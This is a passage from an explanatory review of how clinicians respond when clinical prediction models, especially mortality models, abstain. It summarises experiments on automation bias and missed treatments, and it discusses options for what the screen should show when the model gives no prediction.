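Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested the assumption on a task unrelated to predicting death. They gave 259 clinicians from nine US states, nearly all working in hospital medicine, written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. This condition has three common causes: pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic lung disease. A patient can have any combination of them, or none. Each cause has its own treatment, so every case required three decisions.

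Jabbour and colleagues gave each clinician nine cases, the first three without a model. For the other six, a model scored each possible cause from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the scores most likely to mislead, but could still see the patient's other scores. The results below cover only the decisions for which the researchers had marked the model's score as misleading.

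| | No model | Misleading scores shown | Misleading scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Patients treated needlessly, of those who didn't need the treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Misleading scores led clinicians to give more needless treatment and to miss more needed treatment, as expected from automation bias. When the scores were hidden, needless treatment fell to its level without a model, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the misleading scores.

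The accuracy figures are less reliable than the rise in missed treatments. The difference between 55% and 62% was not statistically significant, while the rise in missed treatments was. When the scores were hidden, accuracy was 58% for patients who needed a treatment and 59% for those who didn't, so overall accuracy should lie between the two. The reported 55% is lower, probably because the researchers fitted a separate statistical model for each measure.

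Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Clinicians may take the model's abstention on pneumonia as a sign that the patient doesn't have it. The researchers had tried to prevent this by requiring every clinician in that group to confirm that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". The other explanation is that diagnoses with a visible score come to mind more easily. If the model gives heart failure a score of 90 and abstains on pneumonia, a doctor may prescribe a diuretic and stop looking for another cause.

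The first explanation fits the results only partly. If clinicians had read abstention as "no", they should also have given fewer needless treatments than they did without a model, but they gave about as many. The margins of error are too wide to rule out a moderate fall, however. Fatigue is another possible explanation, because everyone did the three cases without a model first. That order also means the comparison with working alone isn't randomized, unlike the comparison between the two groups.

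Clinicians' earlier experience seemed to matter. Among the 181 who had never used a decision-support tool in practice, missed treatments rose from 30% without a model to 43% when the model abstained. Among the 78 who had used one, missed treatments rose only from 35% to 37%, and accuracy returned to its starting level of 61%. People may learn from experience what an abstention means. But the clinicians who had used a tool were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to separate these effects. Physician assistants and nurse practitioners lost more accuracy than physicians when they saw misleading scores, and regained more of it when the scores were hidden. Missed treatments rose by 10 or 11 percentage points in both groups.

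The abstention rule in this experiment was much better than any real one, because Jabbour and colleagues built it from the known diagnoses. It hid 28 of the 135 scores, and only about 11% of the hidden ones were correct. A real rule has to guess which predictions are wrong, so it would hide more correct predictions and still show some wrong ones. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much harm abstention prevents. The effect of the abstention message itself might be about the same with a worse rule, since the clinicians couldn't know how good the rule was. They were also answering an online survey, and might be more careful with a real patient.

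### A yes-or-no task with a better result

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online to decide whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. They used 80 photographs on which a model had abstained, chosen so that the model's hidden prediction was right for half of them. Each photograph came with one of four messages. Bondi and colleagues report the first two accuracies directly, and the other two can be calculated from the averages they report.

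| Message with the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| The model deferred, and its prediction | about 59% |

On photographs that the model had got wrong, people who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They were right about half the time under the other messages. Withholding the prediction removed this harm, and telling people that the model had deferred improved their accuracy further. Bondi and colleagues think that people took the notice as a sign that the photograph was hard, so they concentrated more.

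A notice of abstention helped in one experiment and was followed by more missed treatments in the other. The most likely reason is that the screens showed different things. The photograph task had one question, so participants had no model output to rely on when the model abstained. In the respiratory task, clinicians still saw two scores beside the missing one. The participants differed too. Most of those in the Serengeti photograph task had no relevant expertise, and Bondi and colleagues don't expect their result to hold for every dataset or level of skill. They also mainly analysed overall accuracy, which could stay the same while one kind of error replaced another.

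A one-year mortality model looks more like the photograph task, because it makes a single prediction about each patient. But a doctor with fifteen patients on a ward list would see scores beside some names and none beside others, and could take a missing score as a sign of low risk.

People correctly classified 66% of the photographs that the model got right and 51% of those it got wrong. Handing a case to a person may therefore gain little, because the photographs that were hard for the model were mostly hard for people too. The same was true in the comparison of clinicians with Decision2Care.

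### What a missing prediction could do to a dying patient

No experiment seems to have tested how doctors respond when a mortality model abstains, so what follows is inference. A doctor who sees no warning might conclude that the patient isn't dying and put off a conversation they would otherwise have had.

The closest direct evidence is about drug safety. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues gave 120 medical students in their last two years nine prescribing scenarios, each containing one dangerous prescription. With no alert system, students missed the danger in 49% of scenarios. With an alert for it, they missed it in 8%. When the system was running but gave no alert for the dangerous drug, they missed it in 78%. They had been told that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference.

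In the scenarios where the system was silent, it also raised a false alarm about a safe drug, so the silence wasn't the only difference. Some students may have dealt with that alarm and assumed they had found the problem. Similarly, in the respiratory experiment, seeing one answer may have stopped participants from looking for another.

Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI Omission Trust" for treating the absence of an alert as reassurance. They argue that the problem gets worse as clinicians come to trust a system, because the more reliable its alerts seem, the more reassuring it is to receive none. They also expect the harm to go unnoticed, because the record will show that a doctor missed something but not that the software was involved. This is a hypothesis and they present no measurements, but the prescribing results fit it.

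The published rates for Li and Engelhard's intensive care network, with the lower threshold, can be used to estimate roughly how much reassurance would be justified about death in hospital. The figures below are calculated from those rates.

| What the network did | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,290 | 560 | 43% |
| Abstained | 7,780 | 1,050 | 13.5% |
| Called low risk | 7,270 | 120 | 1.7% |
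| Everyone | 16,340 | 1,730 | 10.6% |

A doctor who took abstention to mean "probably fine" would be wrong, because these patients were more likely to die than the average patient. If the software showed only flags, doctors could not tell these patients from the low-risk ones. About 8% of the two groups combined died, but that rate is not accurate for either group alone. The mistake would be far worse in the earlier example of 10,000 patients, where the model abstained on everyone at 49% risk.

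In the Sherbrooke data, alerts could add about 18 code status orders for dying patients per 1,000 stays. But the best model gave no alert for 107 patients who died within the year, and physicians had already recorded orders for about 73 of them under usual care. If the lack of an alert made physicians miss an extra 11 in 100 of these 107 patients, the same rise as in the respiratory experiment, about 12 orders would be lost and the gain would shrink from 18 to 6. If they missed an extra 17 in 100, the gain would disappear. The 11 points come from a different decision and a message that clinicians actually saw, so this only illustrates how small an effect could cancel the gain.

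In the Penn oncology trial, by contrast, conversations became more common even with patients whom the model hadn't flagged. Among all the patients who died, the share with a documented conversation was 19.5% without the programme and 31.4% with it. The programme's weekly emails probably weren't the main cause, because *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* reports that clinicians had already been receiving weekly comparisons with their peers for about a year before the trial. It is more likely that clinicians formed a new habit of thinking about prognosis.

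The weekly list's wording may have helped too. It described its patients as people "who may benefit from" a conversation, which implies little about anyone else. But Penn's clinicians were having conversations in under 1% of encounters with unflagged patients at the start, so a false sense of security could hardly have lowered that rate. It could do more harm at a hospital like Sherbrooke, where most dying patients already get the conversation. Also, patients left off Penn's list had lower scores, so the model was not abstaining on them.

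### What to put on the screen

When the model abstains, a hospital could show the doctor nothing. This takes none of the doctor's time, but it is also the easiest display to misread.

Showing the word "uncertain" is better, but it doesn't tell the doctor whether the patient's outcome or the model's estimate is in doubt. A sound estimate near 50% gives the doctor good reason to talk to the patient now. The respiratory experiment also suggests that having clinicians read a correct definition once and tick a box isn't enough to make them treat an abstention as neutral. A more useful notice would give a number, for example: "No prediction for this patient. Of patients without a prediction, about 14 in 100 die in hospital, compared with 11 in 100 overall."

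A risk range gives the doctor more information. For the 79-year-old woman with heart failure, a range of 34% to 42% is above most of the thresholds suggested for a goals-of-care conversation, so there is no reason to withhold it. A range of 10% to 70% would show that the model can't help much, while 38% alone would look equally reliable in both cases. But doctors might settle on the middle of a wide range, or on the end that fits what they already believed. The photograph experiment gives some support for this worry, since people did worse with the notice and the prediction together than with the notice alone. However, that prediction was a yes or a no, and a range might mislead people less.

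The fourth option is to ask for the missing information. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, argue that "abstain" combines two situations that need different next steps. Sometimes one more fact would settle the matter, and sometimes a clinician should take over. They had language models choose between making a diagnosis, asking for one more piece of information, and deferring to a clinician. They tested the models on 50 synthetic patients, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence revealed, without telling the models how much was still hidden.

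The three models, from the Qwen, Gemini and GPT families, chose differently on 137 of the 200 stages. Qwen returned a request for more information in half of the cases where it already had all the information, while Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of them. Hospital staff would get a very different number of questions about the same patients depending on which of these two models the hospital bought.

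Asking also helped less than one might hope. When Qwen chose its own question, it made a diagnosis in 68% of cases, compared with 57% when it got a randomly chosen fact instead. The share of all cases diagnosed correctly rose only from 38% to 44%, which could be chance, and the diagnoses it made were no more often correct. The extra information seems mostly to have made the model more likely to give a diagnosis.

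Yang and Wu also compared Qwen's three choices with a version that could only diagnose or abstain. The three-choice version avoided 14 of the simpler version's 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of the 105 correct ones. It also made new mistakes, so the overall rate of wrong diagnoses hardly changed. The cases are synthetic, the models are not the strongest of late 2026, and no clinician took part, so the study doesn't show how doctors would answer such questions. It also has no right answers for when a model should have asked or deferred. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a model allowed to ask will ask well.

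For a mortality model, a fixed rule could handle much of this without a language model. The software should ask only if a plausible answer would move the patient's risk across the threshold. Suppose the threshold for a conversation is 28%, and the woman's risk would be 15% if she manages alone at home and 45% if she is mostly in bed. A nurse can find out which is true in a minute, and the answer determines whether the doctor should raise the subject. If the two risks were 33% and 50%, the doctor should raise it either way, so the question would waste the nurse's time. Good things to ask about include how well a patient manages day to day and the stage of a cancer, which the Epic index lacks.

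Some missing facts will reach the record without anyone asking for them. In *DoC*, Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026) train a model that follows a medical conversation and defers until it has enough information to name a diagnosis, reassessing as the conversation goes on. A mortality model could likewise defer on the first day of a stay and give its prediction once the first test results are back. The screen should then show when to expect it. Many stays are short, though, so waiting leaves little time to arrange a talk.

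When no further fact would help, someone has to judge the patient without the model, and the notice can prompt that. Karraz and Shahin point out that the usual protection against automation bias, making clinicians record their own view before they see the computer's output, can't be applied when the software shows nothing. If the software instead states that it is abstaining, the notice could ask the doctor the surprise question and record the answer. But the questions could become too frequent. Stanford's service admitted about nine patients a day, and a model that abstained as often as Li and Engelhard's network would put the question to its doctors four or five times daily. Doctors would probably tolerate that for a while and then start clicking through it.

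### From scoring everyone to vouching for some

When a model scores every patient, doctors have reason to doubt any one score because they know some must be poor. If the model abstains for some patients, each score it does give implies that it is reliable for that patient. Doctors are then trusting the rule for when to abstain as well as the risk estimate, and they may check less.

Some evidence suggests that people treat an adviser differently when it sometimes abstains. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 members of the public made eight financial decisions with an AI's help. For some, the AI replied "No advice available" on two of the middle decisions, chosen at random. Everyone then got sound advice on the last two. Among people who rated their own financial skill highly, 53% of those whose AI had sometimes abstained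 switched to its recommendation, against 38% of those whose AI had always advised. Among the rest, acceptance was slightly lower when the AI had sometimes abstained (68% against 73%), a difference that could be due to chance.

The confident group's acceptance of the AI's advice held roughly steady, while it fell over time among similar people who got advice on everything. The confident group also reported less mental effort. Doctors probably resemble this group more than the others, so a mortality model that abstains might keep their attention for longer. But the advice in the experiment was always good and abstention was random, so accepting more of it could only help. A mortality flag is often wrong about the individual patient. Greater willingness to follow it is welcome if it leads to a conversation, but dangerous if it leads a doctor to limit treatment, because the doctor's doubt is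 the main safeguard there.

A model that gives a percentage for every patient could make clinicians less willing to say "I don't know", which is often the honest answer about a prognosis. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice were less willing to suspend judgment, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy only partly reduced the effect. The participants weren't doctors forecasting death, however.

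Clinicians using an abstaining model therefore need to know more than its accuracy. They need separate death rates for the patients it flags and the patients it calls low risk, because its low-risk predictions are much more reliable than its flags. In the intensive care example, 43% of flagged patients died, compared with 1.7% of those called low risk. Clinicians also need the death rate among patients without a prediction, and the reason for each abstention as far as the software can give it. They should know which groups of patients the hospital has checked the model on, and who is responsible for the patients without a prediction.

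Telling clinicians all this once, before launch, probably won't be enough. If experience explains why some clinicians in the respiratory experiment coped better, practice on past cases with known outcomes would teach more than a definition, especially since doctors on the ward wait a year to learn how a prediction turned out. The hospital can check sooner whether abstention is doing harm. It can run the model silently for a few months, count how many of the patients without a prediction get a goals-of-care conversation, and count again after doctors start to see the screen. If the number falls, doctors are probably taking a missing prediction as good news.
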